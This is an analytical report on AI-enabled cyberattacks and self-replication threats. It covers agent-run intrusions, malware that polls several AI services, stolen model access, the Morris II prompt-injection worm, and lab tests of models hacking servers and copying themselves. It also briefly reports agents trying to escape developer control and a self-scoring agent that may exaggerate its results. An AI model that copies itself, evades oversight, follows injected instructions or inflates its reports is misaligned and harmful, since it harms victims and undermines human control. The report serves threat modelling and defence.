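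The agent's ability to recover from these setbacks is the most important detail for a threat model. A fixed script would probably have stopped until someone with the necessary skill repaired it. Anna Pham, Malbear's founder, says the agent did more in two weeks than its operator could have done without a team, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*. One person with such an agent may therefore do some of the work of the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 tier. That comparison is generous to the agent, though, because the victims had left known flaws unpatched and, according to the agent, a default password on a medical database.

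Much of the human effort came before the attack. Someone had to build the agent's framework, write about 400 lines of instructions and prepare a 78,000-character jailbreak prompt (text meant to override a model's safety training). The instructions made the attack a game in which the agent gave itself up to 50 points for reaching a server and 2,000 for breaking into the security platform. The agent had 3,725 points when Pham found it. Other attackers could reuse these files, and anyone who found the open directory before Malbear could have copied them.

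The extent of the damage is less clear. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear's post does not say whether the researchers checked this with any victim, or whether all 13 organisations were breached. An agent that awards itself points for each success could easily exaggerate. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Cisco flaw to its list of actively exploited flaws on 10 November. Unless CISA was relying on Malbear, this supports the account of how the attack began, but it does not confirm the agent's claim about the records.

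### What cutting off one supplier would do to CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM runs without the command server that defenders often look for and block in a botnet. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency that asks up to four commercial AI services what to do next. Each model votes for an action from a fixed menu, such as stealing data, inserting code into another program or securing lasting access to the machine. CLOSEDQUORUM carries out the action with the most votes. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* explains that DeepSeek's choice wins a tie. If DeepSeek refuses or fails to answer properly, the deciding vote passes to Qwen, then Mistral, then Gemini.

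Suppose DeepSeek and Qwen vote to steal data, while Mistral and Gemini vote to insert code. DeepSeek breaks the tie, so the program steals data. If DeepSeek had already closed the operator's account, inserting code would win by two votes to one. Losing DeepSeek would change what the program did next but wouldn't stop it. With two suppliers left, the program would follow the higher-ranked model if the two disagreed, and with one left, that model would decide alone. Cutting off one supplier would stop the program only if the operator had no working access to the others.

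A ban on Chinese AI services would have a similarly limited effect. Even if it worked perfectly, Mistral and Gemini could still vote, and Mistral's vote would break any tie.

A model that refuses has the same effect as one that is unavailable, so the program needs only one supplier whose safeguards fail. Suppose each supplier has a 70% chance of noticing the abuse and closing the account within a month. If they work independently, the chance that all four do so is 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24%. The chance would be higher if the first supplier to notice warned the others.

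Closing all the accounts could be very effective against copies already installed. The operator's API keys, the codes that give access to each service, are put into the program when it is built. TechSpot reports that the operator has no built-in way to send commands to the program once it is running. An operator who lost all four keys would therefore probably have to infect the machines again with a new version. But Talos, the research group at Cisco where Fetterman works, believes the developer meant to offer the program to other criminals as a service, with separate keys for each. Closing one customer's accounts would leave the other customers' copies working.

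The program also depends on Discord, the messaging service it uses to send stolen data to the operator. If Discord closed that channel, the models could keep voting, but the operator would stop receiving the data. A developer could avoid relying on the AI companies by running open-weight models on a private server, but defenders could then find and block that server.

All of this is based on the program's design. The public version contained placeholder keys and a dummy Discord address, so Talos could analyse the code but never watched the whole system run. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal has used it against a real victim.

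### Why the known cases are an unusual sample

Several of these operations became public because the operators were careless. Malbear found Operation Snowball during a routine search for open directories, and Google's evidence about exploit_agent also came from an exposed server. In the case CybersecAsia describes, the agent itself started a web server in the attacker's working folder, which exposed API keys, target lists and session logs. CloudSEK reconstructed another AI-driven operation from an operator's open home directory. The broader study in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) also relies on chat logs and coding sessions that hackers exposed by accident.

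Careful operators are probably missing from this record, and they may well include the best state teams. That would fit what RAND's experts said about unpublished attacks. Their absence could affect the comparison between models and operators. For example, a Chinese intelligence service running a Chinese model on its own hardware would have no customer account for an AI company to notice, so such cases could be common without appearing in the table.

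The way investigators find cases could also exaggerate the mismatches. Anthropic mainly sees misuse of its own American model, so every Russian or Chinese operator it catches was using a foreign model. A Russian group that used only Qwen would not appear in its figures. The published cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often origin misleads, though they can show that it is an unreliable clue.

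Search methods miss some malware as well. Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with a tool, CAIRN, that looks for traces such as prompts and the addresses of AI services. Malware that fetched its prompts from a private server would leave fewer of these traces. Fetterman expected a boom in AI malware after LAMEHUG, but about a year later he could identify only about nine named families, some of them research demonstrations. CAIRN has since found about 20 more samples. The low count could mean such malware is rare, or much of it is hard to recognise. Google's analysts also note that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, and that the least stealthy operations are the easiest to catch.

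Security companies then choose which discoveries to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. A company has little reason to write a report about a criminal using a domestic model for ordinary fraud. The high autonomy in the table may therefore reflect what companies find interesting more than what most attackers do.

None of the seven cases is an AI system spreading with no human behind it. ToxNetV2 comes closest to self-spread, but it spreads like an ordinary worm and doesn't carry the model with it. Pham says the agent in Operation Snowball was "not rogue" because it did what its operator set it up to do. According to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), sceptics similarly point out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working towards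 goals set by humans. Researchers have so far had to study self-copying models in laboratories. The lack of a known case outside them is some evidence against a large population of independent replicators, since thousands of infected machines would be hard to miss, but it is much weaker evidence against a small one.

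## Listing the ways a model can spread, with malware as a guide

Criminals already use some of the routes by which a model can spread, while others exist only in laboratories. Depending on the route, what moves from one machine to the next can be a terabyte of weights or a paragraph of text, which affects what a copy needs to keep running and who can stop it.

### People copying weights

The simplest way for a model to spread is for people to publish, repost, leak or steal its weights. Each copy remains usable as long as somebody keeps the file and has a machine that can run it, so removing the model requires every holder to delete it. The closest malware equivalent is a hacking tool posted online, which does nothing until a person runs it.

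People sometimes install a copy of a model on a machine they don't own. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a group Google links to China, hosted a model in hacked cloud accounts during a campaign against US medical facilities. This gave the group free computing power and a model that no AI company was monitoring. An account's owner could delete the model, but the group could install it again elsewhere.

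### Replicators that carry their weights

A weight-based replicator copies its own weights and harness to each machine it breaks into, much as a classic worm copies its code. The abilities it needs are close to the steps in METR's chain, and AISI's replication benchmark, RepliBench, tests them separately. An agent running on an open-weight model can easily obtain its weights by downloading them.

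Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in October 2026 that such a replicator might not need a data centre. It could hijack cheap internet-connected devices and split the model across them (TechRadar, *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*). The team ran a model this way on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each.

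Size is the main obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the one open-weight model that could reliably direct the whole copying process in Anthropic's tests takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a TV box. Models small enough for the boxes could not complete the process on their own. Anthropic expects small models to be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

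An infected machine doesn't have to run the model itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory worm built on a local open-weight model. CleverHans Lab, the group behind it, says each machine the worm takes over provides either computing power or a route to further machines. A few powerful computers could therefore run the model for many weak devices, and defenders who found those computers could disable much of the network at once.

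Because a weight-based replicator has no customer account for an AI company to close, defenders have to block its transfers or downloads, fix or isolate vulnerable machines, and clean infected ones.

### Replicators that use bought or stolen access

An API-based replicator copies only its harness, its instructions and some means of access, then sends requests to a commercial model. The harness can run on almost any small server, while the model can be one of the strongest available and far too large for the replicator to copy. But the replicator depends on companies that can stop it. The AI company can close the account, the hosting company can delete the server, and a payment company can freeze its money.

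The type of malware most similar to an API-based replicator is cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines or cloud accounts. In both cases, the victim pays the bill. However, a miner can keep working on any computer that runs its code, while an API-based replicator stops when it loses access to its model.

Using several suppliers would make the replicator harder to stop, as it does for CLOSEDQUORUM. The replicator could also use the roughly 16,000 open Ollama servers, where no AI company sees the requests. Many of those servers offer only small models, so the replicator would probably become less capable.

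### The market in stolen access

Criminals already steal access to AI models on a large scale, to use themselves or to resell. This is called LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), a term the security company Sysdig coined in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Google published a report, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, on 2 November 2026, covering incidents that its Mandiant business handled that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

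In some incidents, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that cumulative charges at some organisations reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. Both figures come from the worst incidents, so they don't indicate the typical loss.

Google found that some groups specialise in breaking into companies while others resell the access through services it calls LLM Mixers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one called Jet Night, which offered unlimited use for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. One thief who supplied it made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1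 million. Other resellers charge by use. Help Net Security cites a later Google report, from November, that gives prices between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies bill by.

These businesses seem to lose keys routinely. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked the keys. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, underground sellers offer discounts of up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account. Infor.pl reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, which could reflect stronger demand, better protection of accounts, or both.

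A replicator could be another customer in this market. If it could earn $60 a month, it could buy access instead of stealing it, and a replacement guarantee would help it survive a closed account. A copy that ran up $20 a day on a stolen key might also be hard to notice, since a large company could easily overlook a loss of about $600 a month. A thousand copies on the same key would cost $20,000 a day and probably wouldn't last long. Stolen access therefore suits copies spread thinly over many accounts, though the replicator would have to keep finding new ones. Google's evidence shows that people can supply this access in bulk, but it doesn't show an agent obtaining access for itself.

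### Ordinary malware that consults a model

A hybrid uses ordinary code for routine work, such as finding machines with a known flaw and copying itself to them. It consults a model only when something unexpected happens. Each copy is a small program that includes a way to reach a model. The hybrid depends far more on vulnerable machines than on the model.

The closest malware equivalent is a botnet whose operator steps in when automation fails. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies botnets, says the 2016 botnet Mirai already ran on many types of device, but a person had to adapt it to each new type of chip. He says the novelty is that AI could automate this work, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

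Most of the components of a full hybrid already exist. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports malware that changes its behaviour while running, and SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes malware that requests new code from Google's Gemini during an attack. ToxNetV2 spreads with ordinary code and uses a model at its controller. A full hybrid would go further by combining these abilities and calling a model to overcome an obstacle to its own spread.

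Closing a hybrid's account with an AI company might achieve little. Suppose its ordinary code can infect 950 of every 1,000 vulnerable machines it finds, and it needs a model's help with the other 50. Cutting off the model would protect only those 50, and the hybrid would carry on as an ordinary worm. Fixing the flaws that the ordinary code uses would protect many more. The company would also have trouble noticing the hybrid, which would make far fewer requests than a replicator that used a model at every step.

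### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Harmful instructions can spread between agents even if no model or other software moves with them. Language models process commands and data as a single stream of text, so an assistant that reads an email may obey an instruction hidden inside it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In 2024 researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit used prompt injection to build a worm called Morris II. Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, says they tested it on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. The attack began with an email containing hidden instructions, which an AI assistant stored with the user's other messages. When the assistant later consulted those messages to write a reply, the instructions caused it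 to include private data and a copy of the instructions. The recipient's assistant could then repeat the process.

To spread, Morris II needs assistants that read messages from strangers and write new ones. The most similar malware is an email worm such as ILOVEYOU, which in 2000 sent itself to the contacts of people who opened its attachment. The researchers tested Morris II only in a controlled environment, not on a publicly available email assistant, so its performance against a commercial product's defences is unknown.

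Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay from February 2026, uses the name "promptware" for malicious instructions of this kind and divides an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the instructions reach the model, for example in an email or a calendar invitation.
2. Privilege escalation: the instructions override the model's safety training.
3. Reconnaissance: the model reveals which data and tools it can use.
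4. Persistence: the instructions stay in the agent's memory or in files it consults regularly.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the internet.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other users, devices or systems.
7. Action on the objective: the agent steals data, commits fraud or does other harm.

Morris II demonstrated every stage except reconnaissance and command-and-control. The essay argues that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, so defenders should assume the first stage will succeed and block a later one. For Morris II, defenders could stop the assistant from storing untrusted messages or from copying their contents into new ones. Requiring a person to approve each email might help less, because in the researchers' scenario users sent the infected drafts themselves.

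A whole persona can also move to a new machine. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, defines each agent with a few text files, totalling about 50 kilobytes, that describe its character and instructions. An agent with access to a cloud account could set up a server, install the free framework and transfer the files. The copy would start with the same character and goals. "Personality self-replicators" is a name for agents that spread this way.

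These agents overlap with API-based replicators, and hosting, AI and payment companies can cut them off at the same points. But the persona isn't tied to any one model, so an agent that loses access to Claude could resume on an open-weight model, perhaps with less skill. Agents can also edit their own files. If some edits made copies better at spreading, those copies would become more common even if no person or agent planned it. Computer viruses are the closest comparison, although most cannot rewrite their own instructions so freely.

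### Three earlier outbreaks

The Morris worm, released in November 1988 by Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, spread far more than he intended. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not keep it out by faking a positive answer. Copies piled up and slowed machines until they were unusable. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* says the outbreak helped make clear the need for internet security norms and laws. Someone testing a replicator could make a similar mistake with an instruction about when to stop copying.

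WannaCry showed how others can reuse a state's tool. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Hackers then built it into WannaCry, a worm that locked victims' files and demanded payment, and the American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The worm disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries, according to CleverHans Lab. The NSA could not withdraw the tool, and a developer could not recall stolen model weights either. The weights would also be more versatile than a single attack tool.

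NotPetya, released the following month, showed how a state attack can spread beyond its target. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to tax software, then moved through the networks of multinational firms that did business there, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. An analyst who considered only Russia's likely targets would have had little reason to warn Maersk, so even threat models centred on states should cover accidental spread.

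### Comparing replicators with worms

The table compares WannaCry with the routes that differ from it most. A hybrid falls between WannaCry and an API-based replicator on most of the properties listed.

| Property | WannaCry | Weight-based replicator | API-based replicator | Morris II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload size | Under 4 MB | Usually gigabytes | A harness and some text | Text or an image |
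| Speed | Fast and automatic | Slow; Anthropic expects doubling over days | Depends on finding new access | Depends on how often assistants write messages |
| Dependence on a fixed flaw | One Windows flaw | None in particular | None in particular | A general weakness of language models |
| Ability to adapt | None | Limited by the model it can carry | Potentially high | Limited by its text and the victim's assistant |
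| Need for a command server | Not needed to spread | Not needed | Not needed, but it must reach a model | Not needed |
| Detectability | High: heavy scanning and locked files | High during large transfers | Lower; requests can resemble normal use | Low; it travels in ordinary messages |
| Whether one patch ends it | It stops the main route | No | No, but closing accounts can | Not with current models |

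Models differ most clearly from malware in payload size. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes if each weight is compressed to half a byte. Transferring it at 10 megabits a second, a slow home upload speed, would take an hour. At that speed, WannaCry would take about three seconds, and a 50-kilobyte persona would take a small fraction of a second. A one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, so it could spread at a useful pace only between machines with much faster connections.

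A weight-based replicator may also run slowly after it arrives. The model on Anthropic's TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. This speed would hinder a replicator less if it could wait for weeks, but it would give defenders more time between its actions. Worms are a poor guide to how quickly the first replicators might spread, because the fastest worms needed neither large transfers nor time to plan.

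Large transfers also make a replicator easier to detect. TechRadar reports that Anthropic expects a trade-off between stealth and speed, because multi-gigabyte files and unusual traffic between machines would leave a noticeable trace. API-based replicators avoid the large files, but a sudden rise in a victim's bill can reveal them, and the AI company has a record of their requests.

Some worms had several ways into a machine long before AI. The Morris worm used several methods, including guessing passwords. NotPetya stole passwords, so it could move from an unpatched machine to a patched one on the same network. CleverHans Lab contrasts its adaptive worm, which looks for different weaknesses on each machine, with traditional worms that defenders can stop by patching one flaw. That description of traditional worms fits WannaCry fairly well, but not Morris or NotPetya. The main difference is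 that an adaptive worm could work out new ways in after its release.

Patching would still help against an adaptive worm, but less than against a worm like WannaCry. Suppose 60 machines share a flaw, and 42 of them also have another weakness that the adaptive worm could exploit. A patch for the shared flaw would protect all 60 from a worm like WannaCry, but only 18 from the adaptive worm. Patches also aren't always available or installed. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the outbreak, but many machines remained unpatched. Some cheap devices never receive a fix. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

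The practical benefit of adaptability is less certain. The laboratory worm spread across a network of Linux, Windows and smart devices, which is good evidence that a model can handle varied machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that current open-weight models could break in and copy themselves, but the targets were simple. Neither result shows how a replicator would cope with administrators actively trying to remove it. Bailey expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence without producing new kinds of attack.

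A model that spreads without a command server has precedents in the Morris worm and WannaCry. WannaCry did have an accidental off switch. Before running, it checked whether a particular web address existed, and a researcher halted most of the outbreak by registering it. An API-based replicator has a more obvious weak point, its model supplier, while a weight-based one might have none.

### Where the comparison fails

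WannaCry had no goals of its own and simply followed its code, so analysts could learn what it would do by studying a captured copy. The behaviour of a replicator built on an AI model also depends on how the model interprets its instructions in each new situation. Two copies with identical files could act differently, and one could drop its original task or adopt another after reading new text. Analysts who examined a single copy could therefore miss behaviour that appears only in other copies.

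This unpredictability could also help defenders. A copy might refuse an instruction or get stuck on an irrelevant problem. Worms can fail too, but unlike a worm, a copy might also be persuaded by a message to shut down.

Goals also affect how likely an outbreak is. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes AI worms that people release deliberately from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and notes that these agents face additional barriers. In controlled evaluations, leading AI agents have tried to copy themselves or escape their developers' control. This is evidence that such behaviour can occur, but weak evidence of how often it would occur outside a test. A deliberate release doesn't require this behaviour, because the person releasing the worm supplies the goal.

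A more practical problem with the malware comparison is that most copies of an open-weight model are used lawfully, and a replicator could use exactly the same weights. Almost nobody has a good reason to keep WannaCry running on an office computer, so antivirus software can remove it wherever it appears. But suppose a scan finds one model on 100,000 machines, and a replicator installed it on 100 of them. Deleting every copy would remove the replicator from those 100 machines, but it would also disrupt 99,900 legitimate users. Defenders need evidence beyond the weights themselves, such as an unfamiliar harness or a model on a machine whose owner never installed one.

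A machine infected by an ordinary worm usually holds a complete copy that can infect others. Infections have to be counted differently when a model is split across several machines, as in Anthropic's system, which is partly why Bailey objects to calling that system self-replicating. If a working copy needs 15 TV boxes, 1,500 infected boxes can hold at most 100 working copies, and removing one box could disable a copy that has no spare box.

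## Testing whether a model can copy itself to new machines

Laboratory tests of self-copying have produced success rates from 0% to 90%, but both the models and the tests varied. Some researchers gave the model access to a second machine and asked it to set up a copy there, while others made it break in first. Before using any of these figures, an analyst needs to know what the model had to do and what the researchers did for it.

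### Why the steps need testing together

An agent that replicates by hacking has to do four things:

1. Find a host: locate a machine that it can reach, that has a weakness, and that is powerful enough for whatever the agent wants to install.
2. Gain execution: use the weakness to run its own commands on the machine, usually with an administrator's rights.
3. Set up inference: copy or download the weights, install the software that runs them, and check that the model answers.
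4. Continue from there: start a new agent on the host, which then looks for the next machine.

Suppose a model completes each of these four steps 80% of the time when researchers test them separately. If the steps are independent, it would complete all four in about 41% of attempts (0.8⁴). It would produce three generations in a row only about 7% of the time.

The true figure could be lower or higher, and only a test of the whole chain can show which. It could be lower because, in separate tests, researchers start the agent at each step with everything it needs, such as a working password or a tidy folder of weights. In a full attempt, the agent has only what it obtained earlier, and it may have lost track of the password among thousands of lines of output. The figure could be higher because an agent that notices a failure can try again or move to another machine.

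Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran such a test and recorded how far each attempt got. The table shows the results for three versions of Anthropic's Claude, as reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

| Attempts that reached each stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started without refusing | 36 | 37 | 36 |
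| Gained administrator control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Put the weights on the target | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the software that runs the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Produced a copy that answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

The three versions would have scored almost the same on a test of hacking alone. The success rate for copying still rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, because the later versions were much better at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting them to run. These are ordinary system administration skills, and developers are unlikely to limit them because paying customers want them too.

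### Early tests without a break-in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran one of the first tests in which a model had to produce a working copy of itself. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, over ten trials the Llama model succeeded in 50% of cases and the Qwen model in 90%. The models also solved problems that arose, for example by stopping conflicting programs or restarting the system. In one scenario the researchers told the model to copy itself and to have the copy do the same.

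The Fudan team later reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target. These results are good evidence that fairly small open-weight models could set up inference by early 2025. The tests did not cover finding a host or breaking into one, because the researchers provided the machine.

AISI's RepliBench, also from 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, replicating onto new machines, and staying on them for long periods. AISI concluded that the five models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly.

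Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but the scoring was generous because it counted ten attempts as a success if any one of them succeeded. A model that succeeded in only 7% of attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but a poor one for an agent that has to get several steps right in a row, or that defenders would notice after its first failure.

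Models did well at tasks such as using the websites of companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to deploy copies and keep access to them. One task, Recursive Replication, came closer to testing the whole process. It required an agent to put copies of itself on a network of machines, and tested whether each copy could do the same. But AISI warned that a model might succeed on every component and still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

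AISI's 2025 conclusion is out of date. Its December 2025 trends report showed the measured capability rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and developers have since released considerably stronger models. The 60% is probably an average over separate tasks rather than the chance that a model could copy itself.

### Palisade's test with a break-in

Palisade combined hacking and copying in one test. It ran the agent in one software container and a vulnerable web application in another, with a private network connecting them. In a single prompt, Palisade told the agent to break into the application, find a password for the machine behind it, and install a working model and harness there. Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments, with four types of security flaw and many versions of the prompt.

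Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Another small model, Qwen3.5-35B, never succeeded, but its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of attempts. Size is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can replicate, and a single new release can make an earlier assessment out of date.

These percentages exclude attempts in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its nine successes were 7% of all runs. The higher figure is better for judging what a determined criminal could do, because Palisade found that the refusals were inconsistent and that describing the task as a hacking contest could avoid them. The lower figure is closer to what would happen if somebody gave the unaltered model the same instructions once.

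Opus 4.6 scored 81% by installing Qwen3.5-122B, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers and Claude could not copy them. The new copy would have Qwen's abilities, so its chance of making the next one would be closer to 19% than 81%. Palisade included the closed models to estimate what open-weight ones might achieve as they catch up. Casanova-Mazet, an expert consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says the trajectory is what is genuinely new.

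Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In the containers, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% against the first target to 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Palisade began each later stage from a saved machine that an earlier agent had successfully set up. Without those saved machines, and with one try at each stage, the chance of completing all three would have been about one in 1,000.

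The chain across four countries used ordinary rented servers and no saved machines. Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and nobody intervened until Palisade stopped the experiment. This is strong evidence that the full chain is possible, but it gives only a weak indication of how often it would work. If each of the three steps succeeded a third of the time, as it did against the first target in the containers, about one chain in 27 would reach the server in India.

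The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw, no intrusion detection, and a password stored where the web application could reveal it. Palisade also named the target in the prompt and chose machines with suitable graphics processors. It did not test whether a model could find such machines on the open internet, but thinks this is likely to be the main bottleneck for a model copying itself outside a test.

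Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, told The Guardian that such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. This is a fair objection to the break-in rates, but it is weaker against the improvement between versions of Claude, because the early version controlled the target every time and still installed a working model on it in only two of 36 attempts. Monitoring could also interrupt an installation, though, and nobody at Palisade was trying to do that.

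### The Toronto worm

CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto tested its worm on a larger and more varied network of 33 machines. The researchers planted common weaknesses on the machines and did not tell the worm what they were. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. This seems to be a mistake, because 23.1 machines is 70% of the network's 33, while 73.8% is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses.

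The worm is better evidence than Palisade's chain that copies can go on to make further copies. The longest line of descent in each run averaged about five generations, and some runs reached seven. The worm also installed itself on 88% of the machines it had broken into, a far higher share than Opus 4 or Opus 4.5. But installation was easier on most of those machines, because only those with suitable graphics processors received a copy of the model. The figure of 20.4 therefore counts copies of the agent, many of which could not have worked alone.

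Much of the worm's capability came from its harness, which divided the attack into phases, recorded discoveries, and supplied technical details the model lacked, such as the exact form of a command. The researchers think small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked these details, and that their reasoning was already good enough. If so, Palisade may have underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it used general-purpose harnesses without adapting them to the task. Anyone who downloads a model similar to the one in the Toronto study would still have to build a harness to have a working worm.

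The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, and used them to exploit those flaws. This is good evidence that it was doing more than repeating attacks from its training data.

The planted weaknesses probably made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's, but the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would want to add. They withheld the worm's code and the name of its model, and plan to give vetted researchers access. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they say only that the model was published in 2025 and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. There are good safety reasons for this secrecy, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

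### Anthropic's separate experiments

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an October 2026 study from Anthropic, tested parts of the process on cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small Nvidia boards and Macs to Google's specialised AI chips. The study tested installation, so it is evidence that a small model can adapt to unfamiliar machines, but not that it can reach them.

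In a second experiment, Anthropic tested whether an agent could spread across eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. Each device's debugging port, which lets software developers control the device from another computer, accepted commands without a password. The agent ran on GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and had to move from device to device and set up inference on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware.

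GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, because its 744 billion weights were far too many for the simulated devices. It directed the spread from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on every device. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would probably have stopped the spread, because no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they failed to make meaningful use of that help.

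In Engadget, Michael Bailey compares a real AI botnet to a dropper, which is malware that gains a foothold on a machine and then installs other code. The botnet would put a small coordination tool on most machines and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. This description fits Anthropic's second experiment better than "self-replication" does. Unlike droppers, though, copies of a model in the study could leave notes for their successors, which then got better at setting up inference.

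Anthropic found that models with up to 30 billion weights make mistakes over the whole process, while Palisade's 27-billion-weight model copied itself across four countries. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tests were different. Palisade's targets were powerful servers, and it counted an attempt in the containers as successful once a single copy answered requests. A model that succeeds a third of the time can occasionally produce a long chain of copies and still be unreliable across eight devices.

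### Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after". They measured past improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability.

Press reports made this sound more definite. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, says that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, but the original projection is that they will reach the level of a model that passed a simplified test. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* includes Anthropic's caveat that it has not demonstrated a rogue AI system spreading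 across real household devices.

A model's general score doesn't reliably predict whether it can replicate. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were both leading models released in November 2025, but in Palisade's test Opus 4.5 produced a working copy in 16% of attempts and GPT-5.1 in none of its 85. A small model could therefore match GLM-5.2's overall score and still fail to replicate. It could also succeed sooner than the trend suggests, since the Toronto worm's better harness greatly improved a small model's performance.

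Ciaran Martin, who accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration", says that running a small model on cheap TVs is not a security crisis. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reproduces a post by Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, who makes a similar point. He calls the engineering interesting, but points to the unprotected ports and separate servers, and says there is not yet evidence of AI worms spreading autonomously in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the same objections.

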